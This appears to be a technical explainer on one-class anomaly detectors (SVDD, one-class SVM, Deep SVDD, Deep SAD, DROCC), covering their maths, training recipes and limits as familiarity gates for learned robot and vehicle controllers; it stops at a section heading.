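# Using one-class anomaly detectors to stop a learned model acting confidently on unfamiliar states

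## Why learned models need a separate test of familiarity

A one-class anomaly detector learns only from familiar examples and gives each new input an anomaly score, which measures how much the input differs from those examples. Engineers can pair such a detector with a learned model that controls a robot, a vehicle or a software agent. The detector is trained on the same data as the model and scores how unfamiliar the current situation is. A rule called a gate then uses the score to decide whether to use the model's prediction, weaken it, or replace it with a fallback, such as a simple safe controller or an expert's action. One widely studied detector, Deep SVDD, trains a neural network to map familiar data close to a fixed point and uses the squared distance from that point as the score.

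A separate anomaly detector is needed because a trained network is a mathematical function that returns an output for any input of the right shape, even an unfamiliar one.

### One curve, three wrong answers

A *state* is the description of a situation that a model receives as input, such as a camera image or a vector of joint angles. Three kinds of model discussed below use states. A *policy* takes a state and returns an action. A *value function* takes a state and predicts future reward, where reward is a number that measures how well the task is going. A *dynamics model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.

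Suppose a vehicle's policy, dynamics model and value function are trained on velocities between −3 and 3, and each must learn a quantity that grows with the square of velocity: how far from an obstacle to start braking, how much speed the vehicle will lose to air drag in the next instant, and the penalty for a crash. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted small networks to x² on the same interval and then tested them outside it. The fit was almost exact inside the interval. Outside it, a network of ReLU units (which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero) continues in a straight line. The curve's slope at the upper edge is about 6, so above 3 the network returns roughly 6x − 9. This gives 27 instead of 36 at velocity 6, and 51 instead of 100 at velocity 10. The vehicle would brake too late, expect too little drag and underestimate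 the crash penalty, and none of the three outputs would indicate that it was unreliable.

The errors differ with other types of unit. With sigmoid units, which flatten out at both ends, the network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU units, which are common in today's transformer models, it returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

A velocity of 6 is *out of distribution* (OOD) here, meaning unlikely or absent under the distribution that produced the training data.

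### Why the model's own confidence is a poor warning

Rejecting a classifier's low-confidence answers can replace a separate detector only if confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that in ReLU classifiers, confidence rises instead.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions and that its output within each region is an affine function, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along the ray from the origin through x. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. In that region, the raw score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants, so the gap between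 the leading class and every other class grows linearly with α. The softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, depends only on those gaps and not on how much data lay near the input. With two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^−gap), so a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the region concerned, and a normally trained network would hardly ever break that condition. Hein and colleagues also tried it out. They took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects. (Pixel values have a ceiling, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images.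 But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the legal range, at least 98.7% of it still drew more than 95% confidence from the ordinarily trained networks.)

Later work mostly suggests that the problem is worse. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, showed that stretching a single feature is enough to cause it, and that under mild conditions it also affects ensembles, which measure uncertainty by how much several networks disagree. Far from the data, the uncertainty settles at a fixed level instead of rising. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods on artificial two-dimensional data, most of which lay within 20 or 30 units of the centre. Near the data, all six were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time. At points 700 to 1,000 units out, the four deep-learning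 methods gave an uncertainty of about zero. As the researchers warn, results on toy data are little guide to how often this happens elsewhere, but they do show that good calibration near the data is no evidence of good behaviour far from it.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) describes one way to fix overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, by replacing the fixed weights of the last layer with a probability distribution over weights. Confidence is then high near the training data and low elsewhere. Rescaling the softmax alone doesn't achieve this.

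There is also a real counter-result. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found across eight datasets of images and text that predictions drift toward a constant as inputs grow stranger, and that the constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input at all. Unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms come to dominate the output. For a classifier the constant is usually an unconfident one, and confidence is then a fair warning after all. (Adversarial inputs, altered on purpose to fool the network, were an exception.)

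Rocha and colleagues attribute the two findings to differences in setting. Networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers continue their last linear trend on unfamiliar inputs, while networks with many inputs or built-in bounds tend to fall back to a constant output. On that account, a value function that takes a handful of velocities as input belongs in the first group, and a policy that takes camera images probably belongs in the second. The constant is cautious in some tasks but not in others. Kang and colleagues trained some of their models to predict a payoff of 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and with these payoffs the fallback favours abstaining. However, a steering policy that falls back to the average steering angle in its training data will drive off the road at a bend.

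Confidence is a usable warning for some models and worthless for others, and Kang and colleagues report that they cannot yet say exactly when a model's output will drift to a constant. That seems to me reason enough to want a check that doesn't depend on the model's own output.

### Why acting is worse than classifying

Unlike an image classifier, an agent helps determine its next state through its actions, so one error can make another more likely. If a policy that imitates a human driver drifts toward the kerb, the next camera image shows a view that rarely came up when the human drove, so the policy is more likely to err again.

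*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) bounds the expected number of mistakes made by a policy that imitates an expert. Let ε be the chance that the policy errs in a state like those the expert visits, and T the number of steps. At each step the policy has a chance ε of going wrong, after which it may, at worst, be wrong for all the remaining steps. That gives up to T²ε expected mistakes, against Tε if each step were a separate classification. With ε at one in a thousand and T at 100, the expected number rises from 0.1 to as many as 10. Quadratic growth does occur on some problems. Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, which lets the learner act, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, and adds those answers to the training data, so an expert must be available during training.

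How badly errors compound depends on the conditions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the quadratic growth comes from the choice of training loss. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses one policy for all time steps, of a type that can match the expert, training with the logarithmic loss reduces the growth to linear, or eliminates it if the total reward at stake doesn't rise with T. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, performance didn't get worse as tasks got longer.

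Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees require the learner to match the expert's action very strictly, which is feasible for a chess move but not for a steering angle. For continuous actions, they constructed problems where any smooth, deterministic imitator makes an error that grows exponentially with T, even though the system is stable (small disturbances die out by themselves). The result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from a fixed dataset without trial and error. Committing to several actions at a time, using certain randomised policies and collecting more varied demonstrations all lessen the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior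 Cloning* (2025) studies such interventions for that reason.

One detail of their simulations bears directly on gates. On the hard test system, doing nothing at all, or acting at random, began worse than the learned policies and ended better than every one of them, because the system's own stability absorbed the disturbance. A crude fallback can beat a sophisticated policy that has wandered off its data. (This was a system built to be hard for imitators and kind to idleness. A drone whose motors do nothing falls.)

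### Learning from one class

An ordinary classifier would need examples of both familiar and unfamiliar states to learn to tell them apart. The training data supplies the familiar states, but the unfamiliar ones are everything else. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) identifies the impossibility of modelling all unknown distributions as the central difficulty of the field.

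Training a model on substitutes for unfamiliar inputs helps only in part. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to have low confidence on noise images. This reduced its mean confidence on photographs of house numbers, which were absent from its training data, from 80% to 33%. But its mean confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of objects, barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%.

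*One-class classification* means learning to recognise members of one class from examples of that class alone. It has long been used for tasks such as monitoring helicopter gearboxes, where there are many records of normal running but few of catastrophic failure. Researchers also call it novelty detection or anomaly detection, often interchangeably. When Salehi and colleagues distinguish the two terms, novelty detection assumes clean training data, while anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples. The distinction matters for logged robot data, which may well contain occasional faults.

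### Rare, wrong and harmful

A one-class detector addresses only whether a state is rare in the data, not whether the model is wrong there or whether acting on its output would do harm. These questions are easy to confuse, but a yes to one doesn't imply a yes to another.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difference between unfamiliar inputs and inputs a model gets wrong with a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. When they doubled the brightness factor, it still got 80.4% right. A detector that flagged every brightened image and no ordinary ones would be perfect at spotting unfamiliar inputs, but it would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one and miss the 6.3% of ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues conclude from tests on 27 out-of-distribution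 datasets that good scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety and don't reliably identify the monitor that catches errors best.

A learned model can become inaccurate even when the states do not change. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out. The learned dynamics model becomes dangerously inaccurate because the same command now has a different effect. If the drone's positions and speeds stay in their usual range, a detector that checks only states cannot detect the problem.

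Harm also depends on the task. An error of a few centimetres in a dynamics model's prediction matters beside a power line but hardly at all in open sky. A policy can also be dangerous in familiar states if it faithfully copies a reckless driver. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) addresses harm more directly. Its detector measures how poorly a robot performs its task in new environments, so it ignores a change of lighting but raises an alarm at a dangerous change in the density of obstacles. However, the robot has to perform poorly for a while before the detector can respond. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring at several levels, from the incoming data through the model to the whole system, which makes a familiarity score one of several checks.

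### Measuring a detector, and what counts as evidence

A detector raises a *false alarm* when it flags a familiar state and makes a *missed detection* when it lets an unfamiliar one through. Raising the score threshold for flagging a state reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, 100% is perfect, and a value well below 50% means that the detector usually scores normal cases higher than anomalies.

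An anomaly score can have a fairly high AUROC and still let most unfamiliar inputs through. Hein and colleagues used an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's lack of confidence as an anomaly score, and it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 85%. But a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

Different kinds of evidence on one-class detectors support different conclusions. Proofs establish what a score must or cannot do, under assumptions that a real robot may not meet. Tests of detection alone give AUROCs on selected anomalies, but don't show whether acting on the score improves anything. Trials on a robot or a simulated vehicle measure what an engineer cares about, because false alarms cause unnecessary stops and missed detections can lead to crashes, but they cover only the disturbances that the experimenters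 staged. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar states is best compared with one that asks equally often at random moments, since extra help improves almost any agent. Gates used during training are the hardest to judge because they change what the model learns, and a better final result is evidence for the detector only if the same algorithm does worse without it.

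## How support vector data description became Deep SVDD

Deep SVDD descends from *support vector data description* (SVDD), which fits the smallest ball that contains most of the training data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) introduced the method, and *Support Vector Data Description* (Tax and Duin, 2004) gave the account that later work builds on. Bernhard Schölkopf's doctoral thesis had already used the smallest enclosing ball, but to estimate how flexible a classifier is. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) kept the ball and used a neural network to determine where each data point lies relative to it.

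### The smallest ball around most of the data

Let x_1, …, x_n be the training states. A ball has a centre c and a radius R. If the ball had to contain every training state, a single faulty sensor reading could inflate it enormously, so SVDD gives each state a *slack variable* ξ_i, the amount by which its squared distance from the centre may exceed R². The problem is to choose c, R and the slacks so as to

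minimise R² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i

subject to ‖x_i − c‖² ≤ R² + ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

The R² term penalizes a large ball, and the sum penalizes leaving states outside it. The number ν (the Greek letter nu), between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two penalties. The ball contains nearly all the states when ν is small and shrinks toward the core of the data as ν grows. Tax and Duin used a constant C in place of the 1/(νn) in the formula above, but ν is easier to work with because it corresponds to a share of the data, as the worked example below shows.

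At the solution, the centre is a weighted average of the training states, c = Σ α_i x_i, where the weights α_i add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(νn). States strictly inside the ball have weight zero, so removing one doesn't change the ball. The states with positive weight, called *support vectors*, lie on the ball's boundary or outside it.

Tax and Duin used this fact to estimate the false alarm rate without any extra data. Suppose one training state is left out and the ball is refitted. If the state was strictly inside the original ball, the ball doesn't change and still accepts it. If the state was a support vector, the ball can shrink and leave it outside. The share of support vectors in the training data therefore estimates the share of new familiar states that the detector will reject. With 30 support vectors among 1,000 states, the estimate is about 3%. No method trained on one class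 alone can estimate the rate of missed detections without assumptions about what the anomalies look like.

### What a kernel does

A ball is often the wrong shape for the data. Suppose a vehicle's log contains only velocities near 0, from parking, and near 25 metres per second, from the motorway. In one dimension a ball is an interval, and the smallest interval around these velocities includes 12.5, which is far from any of them. Kernel methods address this by mapping the states into another space, the *feature space*, and fitting the ball there. In the original space, the boundary of that ball can bend or split into separate pieces.

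A *kernel* is a function k(x, y) that returns the dot product of the mapped versions of x and y without computing those mapped versions. (A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.) For example, suppose the map turns a number x into the list (x², √2·x, 1). Then 3 becomes (9, 3√2, 1) and 2 becomes (4, 2√2, 1), and their dot product is 36 + 12 + 1 = 49. The kernel (xy + 1)² gives the same answer without the lists, since (3·2 + 1)² = 49. This saves little work here, but a feature space can have millions of dimensions, or infinitely many, and the kernel is still a one-line formula.

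As Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, explain, an algorithm that uses the data only through dot products never needs the map itself. SVDD is such an algorithm. The squared distance from a new state z to the centre, measured in the feature space, works out as

k(z, z) − 2 Σ α_i k(z, x_i) + Σ Σ α_i α_j k(x_i, x_j).

The last part doesn't depend on z, so a detector can compute it once and keep it.

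Tax and Duin tried polynomial kernels like the one above and found that the most remote points dominated the description. They preferred the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width s sets how fast it falls. Since k(z, z) is always 1, the squared distance is a constant minus a weighted sum of Gaussians, one centered on each support vector.

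If the vehicle's log held only two states, 0 and 25 metres per second, and s were 5, each state would have weight ½ by symmetry, and the squared distance would be very nearly 1.5 − k(z, 0) − k(z, 25). This is 0.5 at both logged velocities, about 0.65 at 2 metres per second and 1.496 at 12.5. It never exceeds 1.5, so the empty middle of the range now gets almost the highest possible anomaly score.

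Far from the data, all the bumps in the formula fade toward zero, so the squared distance from the ball's center approaches its maximum and even an extremely unfamiliar state stays outside the ball. By contrast, the ReLU classifiers that Hein and colleagues studied become more confident as inputs move away from the data.

The boundary depends heavily on the width s. When s is very small, every training state gets the same weight, 1/n, and the sum of bumps is a *Parzen density estimate*, a classical way to estimate how common different states are by putting a bump on each data point. When s is very large, the result is close to the plain ball in the original space. Tax and Duin drew the boundary for 20 points from two clusters and found that it grew rounder and needed fewer support vectors as s increased from 0.5 to 12.5. They describe the result at middling widths as an edited Parzen estimate,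 with bumps on only some of the points.

The output of SVDD with a Gaussian kernel can reasonably be read as a density-like signal. Ruff and colleagues note that, as the dataset grows, its boundary converges to a density level set, a contour that separates states above some density from states below it. This guarantee depends on the kernel, so it doesn't extend to a neural network.

### Separating the data from the origin instead

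In the same year as Tax and Duin's first paper, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, posed a similar problem: find a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with a probability ν chosen in advance. Their method, the *one-class SVM*, draws a hyperplane (a flat boundary, the many-dimensional version of a line) where SVDD draws a ball. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The one-class version has only one class, so the origin of the feature space stands in for the other:

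minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i

subject to ⟨w, φ(x_i)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every i.

Here φ(x_i) is the mapped state, w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, and ρ/‖w‖ is the hyperplane's distance from the origin. Minimising the objective moves the hyperplane as far from the origin as the data allow, while letting a few training states fall on the origin's side. A new state on that side counts as an anomaly.

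Using the origin to stand in for everything abnormal makes sense with a Gaussian kernel, though the choice is not an obvious one. Every mapped state lies at distance 1 from the origin, on the surface of a sphere, because k(x, x) = 1. Any two mapped states are less than 90 degrees apart because k is always positive. The data therefore form a patch on the sphere, and a hyperplane between the patch and the origin cuts off a cap that contains the patch.

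A ball centred near the patch cuts out a cap too. The algebra takes one line. For mapped states of length 1,

‖φ(x) − c‖² = 1 − 2⟨c, φ(x)⟩ + ‖c‖²,

so requiring this to be at most R² is the same as requiring ⟨c, φ(x)⟩ to be at least (1 + ‖c‖² − R²)/2, which is a condition about one side of a hyperplane. The two methods also solve the same problem for the weights α_i, so with a Gaussian kernel they draw the same boundary. The argument works for any kernel where k(x, x) is the same for every x. With a polynomial kernel the mapped states have different lengths, and the boundaries can differ.

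### Why kernels struggle with large logs and camera images

Fitting either method uses the kernel value of every pair of training states, so without approximations the computation grows at least with the square of the number of states. A robot that logs ten states a second collects 108,000 in three hours. The table of kernel values for those states has nearly 12 billion entries and takes up about 93 gigabytes at double precision.

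Using the fitted detector also takes a lot of computation, because each score requires a kernel evaluation against every support vector. There are at least νn support vectors (proved below for the deep version), so with ν at 0.1 the robot would evaluate the kernel at least 10,800 times for each new state, and it might have to score many states a second.

Even with unlimited computing power, the older methods would still have a problem with their features. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain that these methods fix the feature map in advance, while deep ones learn it. A Gaussian kernel on raw images compares them pixel by pixel, so a white cat can be closer to a dog than to other cats. Raw sensor readings have a related problem, since features with a wide numerical range dominate the distance. If a robot's state lists motor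 temperature in degrees next to joint angles in radians, a few degrees of warming will affect the distance far more than a badly bent elbow. Careful rescaling can fix the sensor problem, but nobody knows how to rescale pixels so that the distance between images reflects what is in them.

### A network in place of the kernel

Deep SVDD replaces the fixed map with a neural network φ(x; W), where W stands for all the network's weights. Ruff and colleagues gave two objectives. The *soft-boundary* objective stays close to the original:

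minimise over R and W: R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max{0, ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² − R²} + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_ℓ‖².

The middle term is the slack penalty in another form, because the smallest slack that SVDD's constraints allow is max{0, squared distance − R²}. The last term is weight decay, a small penalty on the squared weights of each layer ℓ. Without it, the formula is the same as before.

SVDD finds the best centre for a fixed map, whereas Deep SVDD fixes the centre and trains the network that computes the map. If the mapped data are spread out, SVDD needs a large ball to enclose them, but Deep SVDD can adjust the network until they lie close together.

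This freedom lets the method learn useful features from images, but it also causes most of the method's problems. The kernel problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. Training a network ends in some local minimum, so two runs with different random seeds can give the same state different scores. Worse, because the network can move the data anywhere, it can map all states to the centre, both familiar and unfamiliar.

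The *one-class* objective is simpler:

minimise over W: (1/n) Σ ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_ℓ‖².

The one-class Deep SVDD objective has no radius and no ν, and pulls all the training data toward the centre. Ruff and colleagues propose it for datasets that are almost entirely normal. It is equivalent to the soft-boundary objective with ν set to 1, because a radius of zero then minimises that objective. If d_i is the squared distance of state i from the centre, then R² plus the average of max{0, d_i − R²} is at least the average of the d_i for any radius R, and equals it when R is zero.

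The two objectives differ in which training states affect the network's weights. Under the one-class objective, every state contributes to the gradient with a factor of 1/n. Under the soft-boundary objective, with the radius held fixed, only states outside the ball contribute, each with a factor of 1/(νn), which is ten times larger when ν is 0.1. Letting some states stay outside the ball keeps a few sensor faults from changing the radius much, but the faults outside the ball still affect the weights, and more strongly than they would under the one-class objective.

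The one-class version did slightly better on Ruff and colleagues' image benchmarks, which they suggest may be because their training sets contained no anomalies. It is also the version that the software library pytorch-ood implements in *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.svdd*, with advice to keep the radius fixed at zero.

Both versions use the same anomaly score, the squared distance from the centre under the trained weights:

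s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

With the soft-boundary version, an engineer can subtract R² from the score so that states outside the ball have positive scores and states inside have negative ones. Computing a score takes one pass through the network, regardless of the training set's size, and the detector stores only the weights, the centre and perhaps the radius. Training time grows linearly with the amount of data instead of quadratically. These are large advantages over a kernel method for a robot that needs a score at every control step.

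The threshold at which a gate rejects a state need not be the radius R. Cao, Dang and Vo (2026) separate the two in *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD*. This makes sense because R is part of a training objective, while choosing the threshold means deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. They add that commonly used thresholds carry no statistical guarantee about the number of false alarms.

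### The training recipe

The objective alone doesn't produce a working detector. Ruff and colleagues trained theirs in a particular sequence of steps, most of which are meant to keep the network from learning useless solutions.

1. Pretrain an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses each input to a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the input from that list. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error. Ruff and colleagues ran this stage for 350 passes over the data.
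2. Keep the encoder and discard the decoder. The encoder's weights become the starting weights of φ.
3. Run the training data through the encoder once and average the outputs. This average is the centre c.
4. Fix the centre. It doesn't move again, because a centre that could move during training would open the way to *hypersphere collapse*, where every input lands on it and all scores are zero.
5. Remove the bias terms, the constants that each layer would otherwise add to its output, since they make collapse easy too. The simplest way is to build the encoder without them before step 1, so that the centre comes from the same network that training will go on to adjust. (Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales its inputs, usually adds a learned constant of its own. That is a bias under another name and has to go as well.)
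6. Train the weights by gradient descent on one of the two objectives. Ruff and colleagues used 250 passes, the first 150 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and the rest with a tenth of that.
7. For the soft-boundary version only, stop every few passes (five, in their experiments), hold the weights still and solve for the best radius. The weights and the radius live on different scales, so a single learning rate would suit one of them badly.

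The networks were small by current standards. The one for photographs had three convolutional layers and returned 128 numbers per image, and the one for handwritten digits had two and returned 32.

Pretraining does more than save time. Perera and colleagues say that features for one-class classification should be *compact*, so that members of the class lie close together, and *descriptive*, so that different kinds of things lie apart. Step 6 rewards only compactness. Whatever descriptiveness the detector has comes from the autoencoder, which couldn't reconstruct its inputs if it mapped them all to the same place.

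In *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) describe the same two training stages in terms of information theory. Pretraining implicitly maximises the mutual information between an input and the network's output, which measures how much the output reveals about the input. Training on the Deep SVDD objective then reduces the variance of the outputs. If the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with variance σ² in each of p directions, their entropy, a measure of spread, is (p/2)(1 + log 2πσ²), so reducing the variance also reduces the entropy.

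On this reading, a good detector keeps the information and loses the spread, but the Deep SVDD objective has no term for the information. Once step 6 begins, the only thing preserving it is that gradient descent started from good weights and may not move far from them. Suppose a robot's training images vary a great deal in lighting but always show a certain shelf in the same position. Discarding the lighting brings the outputs together, as an engineer would want. But the objective does not depend on whether the network still registers the shelf, and if it stops doing so, moving the shelf won't raise the score.

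### What ν controls

In the soft-boundary version, ν has an exact meaning, which follows from step 7. Hold the weights still and write d_i for the squared distance of state i from the centre. Only the radius is left to choose, and the objective is

J = R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max{0, d_i − R²}.

Raising R² by a tiny amount ε increases the first term by ε. It also brings each state outside the ball closer to the boundary, which reduces its penalty by ε/(νn). If n_out states lie outside, the objective changes by ε(1 − n_out/(νn)). This is negative when more than νn states lie outside, so a larger ball is better. With fewer than νn outside, a smaller ball is better.

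At the best radius, at most a fraction ν of the training states lie strictly outside the ball, because if more did, enlarging it would lower the objective. At least a fraction ν lie on the boundary or outside it, because otherwise shrinking the ball would lower the objective. These two limits are called the *ν-property*. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, established the property for the one-class SVM, where both fractions approach ν under mild conditions as the data grow. Ruff and colleagues proved it for soft-boundary Deep SVDD.

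Suppose there are ten training states and ν = 0.25, so νn is 2.5 and 1/(νn) is 0.4. The four largest squared distances are 9, 4, 2 and 1, and the other six are below 1. Without weight decay, the candidates compare as follows.

| R² | States strictly outside | Total excess over R² | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.6 |
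| 1 | 3 | 8 + 3 + 1 = 12 | 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 5.8 |

The best squared radius is 2. Two states (20%) lie outside the boundary, which is below ν, and three (30%) lie on or outside it, which is above ν. The objective falls at a rate of 0.2 as R² goes from 1 to 2, then rises at a rate of 1 − 2/2.5 = 0.2 as R² goes from 2 to 4, so no other value between 1 and 4 does better.

Solving for the radius therefore takes no real search. One sorts the squared distances, rounds νn down, adds one and takes the distance at that rank, here the third largest. (When νn is a whole number there is a tie. With ν = 0.2 in this example, every squared radius from 2 to 4 gives an objective of 6.5.)

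The ν-property is easy to overinterpret. It applies to the training states, whose distances training has reduced over hundreds of passes, so new familiar states may well fall outside the ball more often than ν suggests. It also holds for one setting of the weights, so a radius solved before the last few passes is slightly out of date. States outside the ball aren't necessarily abnormal, because with ν at 0.25 the ball can leave out a quarter of a perfectly clean log. Even a collapsed network satisfies the property, because if every distance is zero, the best radius is also zero, and every state lies on the boundary with none outside.

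### Deep SAD: adding a few labelled anomalies

A robot's operators often have a few examples of what they want the detector to catch, such as logs of a collision or of a camera with mud on its lens. The kernel version of SVDD could already use negative examples to tighten its boundary. *Deep SAD* (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in their 2019 paper, does something similar for Deep SVDD by adding one term to the one-class objective. With n unlabelled states x_i and m labelled states z_j, where the label y_j is +1 for normal and −1 for anomalous, the task is to

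minimise over W: (1/(n+m)) Σ ‖φ(x_i; W) − c‖² + (η/(n+m)) Σ (‖φ(z_j; W) − c‖²)^(y_j) + (λ/2) Σ ‖W_ℓ‖².

For a state labelled normal, the exponent is 1, so the loss is the squared distance from the centre, just as for unlabelled data. For a labelled anomaly, the exponent is −1, so the loss is one divided by the squared distance. An anomaly's loss is 10 at a squared distance of 0.1, 1 at a squared distance of 1, and 0.1 at a squared distance of 10, so the push away from the centre is strong close in and weakens further out. The number η sets the weight of the labelled states relative to the unlabelled ones, and setting it to 1 worked well in Ruff and colleagues' experiments. With no labelled states, the objective is the same as that of Deep SVDD.

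Dividing by the distance may look like an odd choice when one could just subtract it. Ruff and colleagues tried that, and training diverged, because the objective could fall forever as the anomalies flew off to infinity. A hinge loss, which stops pushing once an anomaly is far enough away, was hard to optimise and performed worse. The inverse has a floor at zero and changes smoothly. (They add about a millionth to the denominator so that an anomaly sitting exactly on the centre doesn't cause a division by zero.)

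Deep SAD requires labelled anomalies to be far from the centre but not near each other, so a collision and a muddy lens can end up on opposite sides of it. An ordinary two-class classifier would instead learn that anomalies look like the labelled ones. Deep SAD's weaker assumption seems right for a category defined only as everything that isn't normal, and it makes the method attractive wherever faults are rare but some have been recorded. *Multimodal Learning for Arcing Detection in Pantograph-Catenary Systems* (2026), for example, builds on Deep SAD to detect electric arcs between a train's current collector and the overhead line.

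Still, the extra term acts only on labelled anomalies. It raises the score of an unlogged failure only if the features that reveal known failures also reveal the new one. That overlap isn't guaranteed, since Hein and colleagues' noise images helped with house numbers but not with other kinds of objects.

### DROCC: inventing anomalies close to the data

When there are no labelled anomalies, we can create artificial ones. In *DROCC* (deep robust one-class classification), Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) assume that familiar data lie on a thin, well-sampled surface within the space of all inputs. If so, most points a short distance from a training state are off the surface and can serve as anomalies.

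DROCC drops the centre and the ball altogether. Its network f returns a single number, positive for familiar and negative for anomalous, and training minimises an ordinary classification loss ℓ:

minimise over θ: λ‖θ‖² + Σ [ ℓ(f(x_i), +1) + μ · max ℓ(f(x̃_i), −1) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, and the maximum runs over all points x̃_i whose distance from x_i is between r and γr. Goyal and colleagues typically set γ to 2. The region is a shell around the training state, and the maximum picks out the point in the shell that the network most wrongly classes as familiar.

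To find that point, the algorithm starts from a random displacement of the training state and moves it by gradient *ascent* on the loss. After each step, it moves the point back into the shell if necessary. With r = 1, a point at distance 0.4 moves out to 1, a point at distance 5 moves in to 2, and a point at 1.5 stays where it is. After several such steps, the algorithm adds the point to the batch as an anomaly and updates the weights by gradient descent. Before any of these steps, the network trains for a while on the familiar data alone. The method resembles adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on adversarial inputs. A network that returned the same output for everything would do badly on one half of the loss or the other, so the collapsed solution no longer minimises the loss.

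Goyal and colleagues require an invented anomaly to be at least r away from *every* training state, but checking them all is slow, so their algorithm checks only the state it started from. An invented anomaly can therefore land on a familiar state. They report that this didn't happen in practice, and they give the invented anomalies a lower weight as a precaution. The shortcut matters for robot data because their argument relies on the surface being thin. If the state is a short vector of joint angles and the robot has visited most of the possible combinations, there may not be much room off the surface.

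The radius r is also a distance between raw inputs, so the motor temperature from earlier causes the same problem here. DROCC–LF, a variant for cases with a few real negatives, uses them to learn how much each direction should count. It was designed for problems like wake-word detection, where a device should respond to the name "Marvin" but not to "Marvelous".

The more serious problem for a gate is that DROCC's objective doesn't constrain the network's output beyond the shell, because it trains only on the data and on points up to γr away. A Gaussian-kernel detector would give its strongest anomaly scores there, but a ReLU network continues its last linear trend, so its output may return to values that indicate a familiar state.

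## What can be proved about the score: collapse, density and inversion

A gate needs a score that is higher for less familiar states. The convergence theorem for Gaussian kernels guarantees this, given enough data and suitable settings, but it doesn't cover Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD's objective permits solutions that give every state the same score, and others that score familiar states higher than unfamiliar ones.

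### What a Gaussian kernel guarantees

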